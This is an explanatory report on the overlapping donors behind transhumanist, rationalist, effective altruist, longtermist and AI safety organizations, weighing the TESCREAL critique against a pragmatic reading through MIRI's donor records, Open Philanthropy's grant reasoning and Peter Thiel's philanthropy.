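# Shared funders of transhumanist, rationalist, longtermist and AI safety organizations

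## The movements and the claim about their money

Since about 2000, a small number of people with fortunes from technology and cryptocurrency have funded organizations in several neighbouring movements at once: transhumanism, the rationalist community, effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety. The main donors are Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; Elon Musk; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022. Nearly all of them gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley, California.

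The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL to group the movements together. Critics who use the acronym can point to the shared money as a sign of one ideological project. Others attribute the overlap in funding to rich people choosing among related causes for reasons that differ from donor to donor.

### The movements

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond present biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957, and an organized movement developed in the late 1980s. A typical organization is the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998 to give the idea more academic standing, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to Gebru and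 Torres's work.

The rationalist community formed around blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. LessWrong remains typical of the community's organizations. Members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to reason better, and many concluded early that advanced AI would matter enormously for humanity.

Effective altruism uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. It took shape in Oxford in 2011 with the Centre for Effective Altruism, around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The movement focused first on global poverty, but its career-advice service, 80,000 Hours, now ranks AI safety research and AI governance highest.

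Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, since most people who will ever live may live then. Torres, a former longtermist, dates the word to 2017 in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru. The Future of Humanity Institute, the typical longtermist organization, is older than the word. Bostrom directed it at Oxford until it closed in 2024.

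An AI safety organization works mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, through research, policy or advocacy. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is a typical example. The field has grown quickly. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by subject and found that the share on AI safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The field's boundaries are hard to define. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), another study of published research, counts the companies Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, along with a British government institute, among the organizations that do AI safety work. Under that broader definition, buying shares in Anthropic would count as funding AI safety. The narrower definition above separates such investments from charitable donations.

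The movements also overlap. Globaia lists Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute under both transhumanism and longtermism, and MIRI under three ideologies. Torres says the Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

### The bundle thesis

Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres published their paper on the TESCREAL bundle in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, about a year after the acronym began circulating. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, with no separate letter for AI safety. Extropianism, the first organized form of transhumanism, was strongly libertarian and had its own institute from 1988. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring an abrupt break in history. Modern cosmists, above all the AI researcher Ben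 Goertzel, look forward to minds spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.

The acronym began as shorthand. Torres explained in the Truthdig conversation that the paper became unmanageable when it listed every affiliation of people like Bostrom, who was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, was a close colleague of Goertzel and helped to found longtermism.

In the paper, Gebru and Torres ask why anyone set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, they answer that the values behind much of the effort are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They add that the people building AGI use the language of safety to escape responsibility for harm their systems already do. They don't mention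 any donors in that statement of their thesis.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives four reasons why Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one bundle. The first is descent. In the paper's words, the ideologies "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics", by way of transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and many people today belong to several of the communities. The second is a shared eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. The third is discriminatory attitudes, for which Gebru and Torres cite a preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, whom they regard as a scientific racist. The fourth, which involves the donors, is influence, especially in the technology industry.

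Jaiswal's account of that passage names eight current and former billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or to their vision of the future: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried, OpenAI head Sam Altman and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a later part of the paper, on the organizations that pursue AGI, Gebru and Torres trace some of the funding. Globaia's references to that part include Thiel's support for Yudkowsky's institute, early investments in DeepMind by Thiel and Tallinn, the pledge that launched OpenAI in 2015, and FTX's stake in Anthropic. Gebru and Torres write that AGI research has become "a multi-billion dollar endeavor funded by powerful billionaires and prominent corporations", a line Morris quotes in *What is TESCREALism?*, a newsletter essay on the paper.

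Money plays a fairly small part in the argument. Gebru and Torres use it to show how far the ideologies reach. Their case that the seven ideologies belong together rests on shared ancestry, membership and ideas, and most of it would be no stronger or weaker if the same sums had come from many small donors. They also grant that not everyone who works toward AGI holds these views.

Retellings tend to give the money more prominence. Morris calls the debate about AI's existential risk "substantially Peter Thiel-funded" and describes something close to a conspiracy of tech elites, which goes well beyond the four grounds. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the paper when it describes Musk and Thiel as early investors in an AI company, then uses that background to help explain AGI's political programme. Silva, drawing on research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, lists "overlapping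 funding networks" among the things that make AI safety a community, along with shared methods and a shared concern with catastrophic risk.

Gebru has emphasized money more in conversation than in the paper. At the Truthdig event, held before the paper came out, Gebru complained that AI researchers now had to deal with effective altruists "because that's where the money comes from", and gave Anthropic's early funding as the example. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* with a similar emphasis. In *Introduction for the special issue*, its editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish.

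### What funding records show and hide

A shared funder is a donor or fund with documented gifts to organizations in at least two of the movements. A single gift to MIRI does not make a donor a shared funder, even if a critic associates MIRI with several ideologies. The requirement that gifts be documented matters because the records are incomplete, and each kind of record omits different information.

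Private foundations in the United States have the best public records of their giving. Each year a foundation must file a public return, Form 990-PF, that lists the recipient, purpose and amount of every grant. With an extension, it has until the middle of November to report on the previous calendar year. The return covers only that foundation. If the person who funds it also gives personally or through a private company, no public return records the gift, since personal tax returns are confidential. The recipient's own return rarely identifies the donor either, because a public charity reports its large donors to the tax authority but can remove their names from the public copy, which then shows how much came in but not from whom.

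Grant databases are quicker and often give reasons as well as sums. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, publishes one, as does the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process whose main funder is Tallinn. But no law requires these databases. Grantmakers choose what to include, and an entry may record a recommended grant, which can differ from what was paid.

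Recipients sometimes publish lists of their donors, which can reveal gifts that appear nowhere else but can also mislead a reader who simply counts names. *Supporters*, the donor page of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, lists Tallinn among the major donors and SFF separately among the sources of grants, with no amounts or dates. A reader might count two backers, though much of the money probably came from Tallinn's fortune. The page also credits the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that itself depends on donations, but doesn't identify the original donors of that money.

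Intermediaries make donations harder to trace and add up. A donor can put money into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity, take the tax deduction at once and suggest recipients later. The public record then shows a grant from the sponsor. Regranting, in which a funder gives money to chosen individuals who decide which projects receive it, adds another step between the donor and the project. Researchers will miss the original donor if they look only at the last payment, and will count the same dollar two or three times if they add up every payment along the chain.

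Some donors ask recipients not to name them, and those gifts may leave no public record. When a donor gives cryptocurrency on a public blockchain such as Ethereum's, anyone can look up the time and size of the transfer. But the sender and receiver appear as strings of characters, so the donor is unknown until someone connects the string to a person. The token's price can also fall sharply between the day a charity receives it and the day the charity is able to sell it, so two honest reports of the same gift can differ by a large factor.

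Even a complete record would need sorting, because people use "funding" to mean gifts, recommendations, pledges and investments. In a gift, the donor gives money permanently and gets no financial return; a grant is a gift from an institution, usually for a stated purpose. A recommendation is advice to whoever holds the money. For instance, Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A pledge is a promise to give, which the donor may pay late, in part or never. An investor gets a share of a company in exchange for money and hopes to make a profit.

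Mixing the four gives a very different picture of the funding. Globaia's list "Where the money went" has eight items, all taken from the paper. Five carry dollar figures, which add up to about $1.54 billion. Nearly 98 percent of that is one pledge, the $1 billion that Musk, Thiel, Altman and others promised to OpenAI, and one investment, the $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic. The gifts and grants come to less than $37 million. The list also wrongly names xAI, Musk's AI company, as the recipient of a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Jaiswal says the eight billionaires contributed "tens of billions of dollars" to the bundle, a total that would be hard to reach with gifts alone.

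### Two readings of the same money

On the single-project view, overlapping funding shows one ideology advancing through several organizations. The movements have common ancestors and members. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that even effective altruism, whose members usually trace it to Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty, has roots in the AI circles around Yudkowsky that the official history omits. On this view, a donor who funds life-extension research, a rationalist website, a longtermist institute and an AI laboratory is supporting the same hope each time, that technology will remake humanity and that a small number of very intelligent people should bring this about. Donors choose recipients who think as they do, the recipients train the next generation of advisers, and the advisers tell donors where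 to give, so the network can grow without a conspiracy, while people with other worries about AI struggle to find funding. Disagreements within the network are compatible with this view. Torres holds that people who want to hurry AGI and people who fear it differ mainly over how likely it is to kill everyone, and picture much the same future if it does not.

On the pragmatic view, donors support neighbouring causes for separate reasons, not as part of a shared programme. For years only a handful of organizations worked on the dangers of advanced AI, so any donor who took those dangers seriously was bound to fund the same few groups. The donors came from one industry, often lived near one another and read the same blogs, which led to overlapping gifts without any common doctrine. One may want to live longer and another to prevent a catastrophe, and each may think the other's philosophy is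 mistaken. They can fund one project at an organization while disliking the rest of its work, and they can stop. Their other giving, to malaria prevention or to politics, often has nothing to do with AGI, and some recipients build the technology that others campaign to halt. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether a label for such a loose set of beliefs tells us anything.

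## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: one recipient of nearly all the donors

If shared funding is a sign of shared belief, the evidence should be clearest at MIRI, whose records include every main donor except Musk. The Future of Life Institute, a charity Musk has funded, gave MIRI $412,252. MIRI publishes a running total for each donor who has given at least $5,000 and wishes to be named. The table compares six donors' totals in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated on April 30, 2026, with their totals in the November 2021 edition.

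| Donor | Total by November 2021 | Total by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | not listed | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Alameda Research (Bankman-Fried's trading firm) | $113,226 | $132,226 |
| Sum | $22,994,939 | $28,099,032 |

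The 2026 figures total about $28.1 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 57 percent and the Thiel Foundation less than 6 percent. Morris's phrase for the debate about existential risk, "substantially Peter Thiel-funded", is a poor description of MIRI's income over its whole history. It fits the early years better, because MIRI's entire budget for 2009 was $541,080, and Thiel's $1.6 million would have paid for about three years at that rate. Open Philanthropy's largest grant, $7.7 million in 2020, was about what MIRI spent that year.

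### Gaps and double counting

The six lines represent only five fortunes, since most of SFF's money comes from Tallinn. His line and SFF's total $5,003,447, which would make him almost as large a donor as Buterin. Listing them separately overstates the number of donors but doesn't change the $28.1 million total.

It is also easy to count the same grant more than once. Open Philanthropy's database, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) and MIRI's own totals all include a $500,000 grant to MIRI from August 2016, so adding the three sources together would count it as $1.5 million.

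Matching gifts also make MIRI's totals harder to interpret. The totals include "matching funds leveraged", which is money that one donor paid because another had given. In December 2025, for example, SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors, so a $5,000 gift could bring in $10,000. If MIRI credits the extra $5,000 to both the person who gave and SFF, the totals add up to more than the institute received. MIRI does not explain in the list how it credits matching funds.

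Some grants passed through MIRI to other projects, including $100,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. MIRI seems to have left that money out of its donor totals, at least until 2021. Open Philanthropy's five grants for MIRI's own work total $14,756,250, within $1,800 of the amount listed for it in November 2021.

Anonymous donors leave the largest gap. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page ranks an anonymous Ethereum investor first among its donors, ahead of Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes the investor's main gift, a block of cryptocurrency tokens that the institute sold for $15,592,829. According to that announcement, the same investor had given $1.01 million in 2017, which MIRI (2017) called its largest donation up to then, but the ranking attributes the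 2017 gift to a different person. MIRI's pages are therefore inconsistent about how many anonymous donors there were, and outsiders can't find out whether any of them also funds transhumanist or effective altruist groups.

Two gifts from early 2026 are missing as well. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from another anonymous donor. Most of Open Philanthropy's money also comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, so with the $10 million, that fortune has probably supplied more than the anonymous investor at the top of the ranking. Adding these two gifts and the known anonymous ones from 2017 and 2021 raises the total from $28.1 million to about $57.6 million, a third of it from people whose names are not public.

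### Three purposes, one institute

The total of a quarter-century of gifts also combines payments for very different work. Yudkowsky founded the institute as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the first money. They wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. Its early tax returns gave the aim as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Earlier in 2000, Yudkowsky had sent extropian and transhumanist mailing lists a plan for reaching the singularity.

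By about 2003, Yudkowsky had realized that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily share human morality, and the institute turned to making such machines safe. MIRI (2025) describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as research on avoiding catastrophe, which omits its original aim of speeding up the development of such machines.

| Period | Main aim | Dated gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2004 | Bring about superhuman AI sooner | Founding money from Brian and Sabine Atkins |
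| About 2005 to 2012 | Make such AI safe and interest the public in the singularity | Thiel: match of up to $100,000 (2005–06). Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans: match of up to $125,000 (2010–11) |
| 2013 to 2022 | Mathematical research on safe AI | Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer: $500,000 (2014). Open Philanthropy: $500,000 (2016), $3.75 million (2017), $2.65 million (2019), $7.7 million (2020). Buterin: $763,970 (2017), $4.4 million (2021). Anonymous: $1.01 million (2017), $15.6 million (2021) |
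| Since 2023 | Campaign to halt the development of superintelligence | SFF: $1.6 million match (2025). Anonymous: $2.9 million (2026). Moskovitz: $10 million (2026) |

Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006, while it still had close ties to transhumanism, and helped to pay for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford that May. The institute had sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005, and in 2007 it made Goertzel, the cosmist, its director of research. Thiel's support for the institute is critics' best example of a donor backing several of the TESCREAL ideologies through a single organization.

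The institute sold the Summit in December 2012, took its present name a month later, and cut back on outreach during 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. Thiel's support appears to have ended by 2015, because the 2021 list places his foundation among donors who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Thiel has since complained that the group became too pessimistic about technology. Tallinn kept giving, but most of the new money came from Open Philanthropy and from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. Buterin's 2021 gift was one of several he made at the time, including a much larger one to the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-ageing charity, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell*.

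MIRI began to scale back its research in late 2020 and 2021. MIRI (2024) explained that the work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and that only an international suspension of frontier AI research was likely to prevent an extinction-level catastrophe. The institute moved into public communication and policy from 2023. It didn't know how many of its earlier funders would support the new work.

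Some donors paid for MIRI's new work without having chosen it. The anonymous investor who gave MIRI $15.6 million in 2021 let it spend no more than $2.5 million in each of the next four years, with the rest available in 2025. At least $10.6 million was therefore left for 2023 and later, when MIRI was no longer mainly the research group the investor had known.

MIRI tested donors' interest in December 2025 with its first fundraiser in six years. It hoped to raise $6 million and raised $3.4 million. About 350 donors, more than half of them giving for the first time, contributed $1.8 million, and SFF's match supplied the rest. The two large gifts of early 2026 then helped to roughly triple the institute's reserves. MIRI had expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, so Moskovitz's donation alone would cover more than a year. Buterin's total has not changed since 2021. Open Philanthropy's rose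 by $1.17 million between the two lists, but without dates the lists don't show how much of that came after the change of aim.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave despite its doubts

Open Philanthropy has explained its gifts to MIRI in more detail than any other donor. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, was then a head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell (2010) took the risks of AI seriously but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In 2011 Karnofsky raised such doubts with Tallinn, whom Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls "a major MIRI donor". In the exchange, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn defended the Summit as a place to spread ideas and hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it strayed from expected behaviour.

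In May 2012, Karnofsky set out the case against giving to the institute in a long LessWrong essay called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Much of it concerned the institute's plan to work out goals that a vastly superhuman AI could pursue safely. Karnofsky thought such an AI would still lead to disaster more than 90 percent of the time, even if a hundred experts had checked the design, because one small error could be fatal and nobody could test the plan first.

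Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides what to do. Karnofsky argued that people could build very capable AI as a tool, which would be much safer and might help them solve the remaining problems. Finally, the institute's scenario seemed to depend on a sudden jump to general intelligence, which he found unlikely.

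In the rest of the essay, Karnofsky questioned the institute's competence. He argued that it had few impressive endorsements, and that its staff seemed to think they were more rational than other people but had achieved little to support this. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating.

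Supporters had pointed to Thiel, the institute's most famous donor, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers. Karnofsky had watched both speak at the Summit, and in 2012 he suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to him to want faster innovation in general, while the institute's central belief was that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suggested that the two men might have given because they liked the Summit or wanted to encourage ambitious technology. This was an outsider's impression, and he was arguing that the endorsements were weak.

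Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, accepted the criticism of its past management. In a comment under Karnofsky's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute had been able to "hang on long enough to hire Luke" only because funding was available. The early donors had kept it going through years of poor management.

The argument continued in person in 2013. MIRI (2014) published a transcript of the meeting, to which Karnofsky brought two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. (Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.) Karnofsky began by recalling conversations in which the three had agreed that MIRI was pursuing "a bad strategy". Yudkowsky argued that civilization was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians were the best people to recruit, or that designers had to build in safety from the ground up.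 Amodei questioned whether an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained statistical components that nobody fully understood.

Karnofsky's opinion of AI safety as a cause changed more than Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's research. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that experts had good reasons not to worry about AI, perhaps including the distinction between tools and agents. Getting to know AI researchers undermined that guess. He published the essay on September 6, 2016, the day MIRI (2016) announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy.

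Before making that grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt, and eight outside academics helped review the work. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers admired one paper but on the whole found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it could support.

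So Open Philanthropy rejected the idea of giving about $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 instead. It gave several reasons for giving anything at all:

- Its own assessment might be wrong, as few people were qualified to judge the work and MIRI had been thinking about the problem for longer than almost anyone.
- The grant could bring more technical researchers into a neglected field, and MIRI's unusual pessimism added to the range of views there.
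- MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and the advisers thought it deserved some reward for that.
- MIRI's staff had spent a great deal of time on the review.
- MIRI seemed "particularly well-aligned with our values, particularly with respect to effective altruism".

Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. It expected to stop renewing its support within two or three years unless the case for the research improved.

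A year later, Open Philanthropy gave far more, $3.75 million. Its write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), attributes the grant largely to one very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The review covered MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The write-up adds that the balance of the advisers' opinions "still leaves us skeptical". Even so, Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. By then it had made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

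A committee on support for effective altruism set the amount of the next grant by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes the pros and cons as largely unchanged. The 2020 grant was fifteen times the size of the first, though it covered two years instead of one.

### Shared belief among MIRI's donors

Open Philanthropy's record contains evidence for both interpretations of the funding. It compared MIRI's best work to that of an unsupervised student, and many funders would have stopped there. Open Philanthropy continued partly because it regarded MIRI as part of its own community. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for Open Philanthropy in 2015, and Paul Christiano, the most optimistic of the technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI's researchers. Proponents of the single-project view can reasonably say that trust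 within a network partly took the place of the usual evidence of results.

But a funder can trust people without agreeing with their doctrine. Open Philanthropy doubted the research that was MIRI's main activity. Its strongest argument for the grant was that hardly anyone else was working on the problem, so even an unpromising approach might be worth half a million dollars as a hedge. This is the reasoning we would expect if the pragmatic view is right.

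The dates of the donations are also a reason not to treat the six donors as a coalition. The Thiel Foundation had stopped giving before Open Philanthropy and Buterin started. Alameda had made most of its donations by November 2021, more than a year before MIRI turned to campaigning. Only Tallinn, who gave directly and through SFF, supported MIRI from its years as the Singularity Institute into its present campaign.

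The donor list shows that several rich people each thought one small institute was worth funding at some point. Given the institute's subject, most of them probably expected advanced AI to matter a great deal. This doesn't show that they agreed with seven ideologies, and the list includes no reasons for the donations from Buterin, Tallinn and the anonymous investors.

The gifts of 2025 and 2026 seem hardest to explain on the single-project view, because they fund a campaign against building superintelligence. Torres's claim that AGI's opponents and enthusiasts picture much the same future may explain them, and MIRI's wording gives that claim some support. In its 2024 update, MIRI argues against building superintelligence "before we're ready", which leaves open building it later. Donors who hope for superintelligence eventually could therefore fund the delay alongside donors who only want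 to avoid being killed by the first such machines.

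## Peter Thiel and the Thiel Foundation

Thiel was the first of the main donors to support several of these movements at once, and MIRI was one of many futuristic groups he funded. He gave mostly through the Thiel Foundation, which he set up in 2006. The magazine profile *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014) put the foundation's giving at about $13 million to $15 million a year. Inside Philanthropy's guide for grant-seekers, *Thiel Foundation*, gives a lower average of $4 million to $8 million. On either estimate, the $1,627,000 that MIRI credits to the foundation in total is less than half of one year's giving.

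### Early gifts

Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, and the next year the two men created the Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes this account from *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's book about Sam Altman. According to Hagey, the Summit became a prominent forum over six years for futurists, transhumanists, extropians, AI researchers and science fiction authors. Thiel was therefore helping to fund a meeting place for several movements.

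In May 2007 the Singularity Institute announced a $400,000 matching campaign, and Thiel provided half of the matching money. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reports that the campaign was meant to fund a research programme on "safe, stable self-improving systems". A video released with the campaign included interviews with Aubrey de Grey, who works on reversing ageing, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Thiel also gave money to their organizations.

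Thiel made his largest early pledge in September 2006, when he promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had established to support research on postponing ageing (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research*, 2006). His aim was transhumanist, as he hoped the work would allow many people already alive to enjoy "radically longer and healthier lives for themselves and their loved ones".

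But most of the $3.5 million seems to have been conditional. According to Digital Journal's *PayPal Co-Founder Funds Controversial Group Hoping to Make Humans Immortal*, Thiel would pay $500,000 over three years for a pilot project under de Grey. The other $3 million was probably matching money, because Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, September 25 2006* announced the pledge together with "a $6 Million Challenge to Us All". The two figures would fit an offer of 50 cents for every dollar others gave, so Thiel would have owed the full $3 million only if they gave $6 million. Inside Philanthropy, however, records the whole $3.5 million as a gift.

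In 2008 Thiel co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which aims to build floating cities outside the reach of existing governments. He pledged $500,000 that April, and in February 2010 he added a $250,000 grant and offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. By 2011 he had reportedly given $1.25 million, about three-quarters of what his foundation gave MIRI in total. Seasteading is not one of the ideologies in the TESCREAL acronym, though it shares extropianism's libertarian streak. Its aim is the political one of letting people try new kinds of government at sea. Parloff noticed that by 2014 Thiel spoke of the project "almost in the past tense" and called it technologically and culturally difficult.

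### The "Breakthrough Philanthropy" evening

In late 2010, Thiel brought many of these causes together at an event at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts. Representatives of eight organizations each spoke for about five minutes to a couple of hundred wealthy people. Some accounts date the event to November, but Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy* (2010), a December blog post by one of the guests, describes it as having taken place "last night".

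Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* gives the terms of Thiel's offer. The Thiel Foundation would match guests' donations to the eight groups dollar for dollar until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per group per guest. The reporter guessed that 200 people were there, so the foundation could have owed up to $1.6 million, or $200,000 for each group. Reaching that total would have required every guest to give the maximum to every group, which seems unlikely.

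The table shows how closely each group matches one of the ideologies in Gebru and Torres's bundle.

| Organization | Aim | Nearest ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity Plus (formerly the World Transhumanist Association) | Promote transhumanism | Transhumanism |
| SENS Foundation (de Grey's newer organization) | Reverse ageing | Transhumanism |
| Foresight Institute | Develop nanotechnology, partly to repair bodies cell by cell | Transhumanism |
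| Singularity Institute (now MIRI) | Make superhuman AI safe | Singularitarianism, rationalism |
| Singularity University | Teach people about fast-moving technologies | Singularitarianism |
| Seasteading Institute | Found independent cities at sea | None, with some overlap with extropianism |
| Santa Fe Institute | Study complex systems | None |
| X Prize Foundation | Award prizes for inventions, such as cheaper genome sequencing | None |

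Five of the eight groups fit the bundle fairly well. Thiel also asked other rich people to support the groups as a set, which goes further than donating to each one separately. The evening is therefore one of the best examples critics could cite for the single-project view.

Thiel's explanation covered all eight groups, including the three that don't fit. In his speech, he distinguished "extensive" technologies, which "take things that are working and replicate them", from "intensive" ones, which make the best existing things "qualitatively and dramatically better". He wanted more of the intensive kind. He conceded that the groups' plans might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders, but argued that anything nobody had done before would.

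In an interview the day before, Thiel said that Americans had become pessimistic partly because they no longer expected life to get dramatically better. He thought only a "technological vision of the future" could supply a positive story about building a better society. He thought people in the technology industry would be receptive, since they had made their money there and could reinvest some of it in nonprofits with a similar orientation. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* reproduces the interview from the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

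In these remarks, Thiel gave technological progress as his reason for the gifts. He did not argue that advanced AI threatened humanity, that future generations had a special claim on donors, or that these eight charities did the most good per dollar. An AI safety researcher, a longtermist or an effective altruist would probably have started with one of those arguments.

### Stagnation as a motive

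Thiel applied the same reasoning to his other projects of the time. Beginning in 2010, the foundation offered 20 people under 20 grants of $100,000 each to pursue their ideas outside college. Later fellows included Vitalik Buterin. A flyer for the fellowship, *Got an idea that will change the world?* (2010), promised support from veterans of "Facebook, Paypal, and the Singularity Institute". The inclusion of Yudkowsky's small charity alongside Facebook and PayPal suggests that Thiel regarded the institute's people as part of his own network. Yet a single year of fellowships cost $2 million, more than the foundation gave the institute in total.

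Another programme, Breakout Labs, donated to companies, which charitable foundations rarely do. It supported 19 start-ups in about two years. One of them, Modern Meadow, received $350,000 to grow leather and meat from animal cells. Breakout Labs excluded websites, social media and other information technology, because Thiel believed progress in computing had hidden a slowdown in energy, transport, medicine and space travel. He told Parloff that a good gift should do some good by itself and "draw awareness to a broader set of issues", and Breakout Labs was meant to draw attention to the slowdown.

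Thiel thought the slowdown could end in catastrophe. He argued that if poorer countries adopted the rich world's way of life without major new technology, oil prices and pollution would soar. He also argued that without growth, political instability would lead to war, and that war or a related disaster could kill everyone. He called this possibility a "secular apocalypse" in a 2007 essay. Thiel shared the fear of human extinction that motivates many longtermists and AI safety researchers, but he expected the danger to come from too little new technology, while many of them expected it to come from new technology itself. This difference mattered little when a handful of obscure groups were asking for money, but it became very important once some of them wanted to halt the development of AI.

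### Leverage Research and the 2013 summit

Thiel's closest documented link to effective altruism is through Leverage Research, a private institute that the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011. Its staff tried to improve people's abilities by studying their beliefs through introspection, and it recruited among rationalists and effective altruists. Anders found its first rich backer, Tallinn, at a Singularity Summit, a conference Thiel had helped to create. Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* recounts how Anders approached Tallinn there and soon obtained $100,000 from him, followed by "further hundreds of thousands from Peter Thiel". Thiel declined to comment.

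Thiel spoke at the first effective altruism summit, which Leverage organized in 2013 and hosted in its house in Oakland. One participant's diary, The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit*, notes that he had funded some of the groups present. According to the diary, he argued that the world would gain more from inventing useful technologies than from copying existing ones, and spoke repeatedly of moving "from 0 to 1". This was his distinction between intensive and extensive technology, and much the same argument he had given the donors in 2010. He later used the phrase as the title of his 2014 book, *Zero to One*. His appearance shows contact with the movement and sympathy for some of its members, but it is weak evidence that he shared its philosophy.

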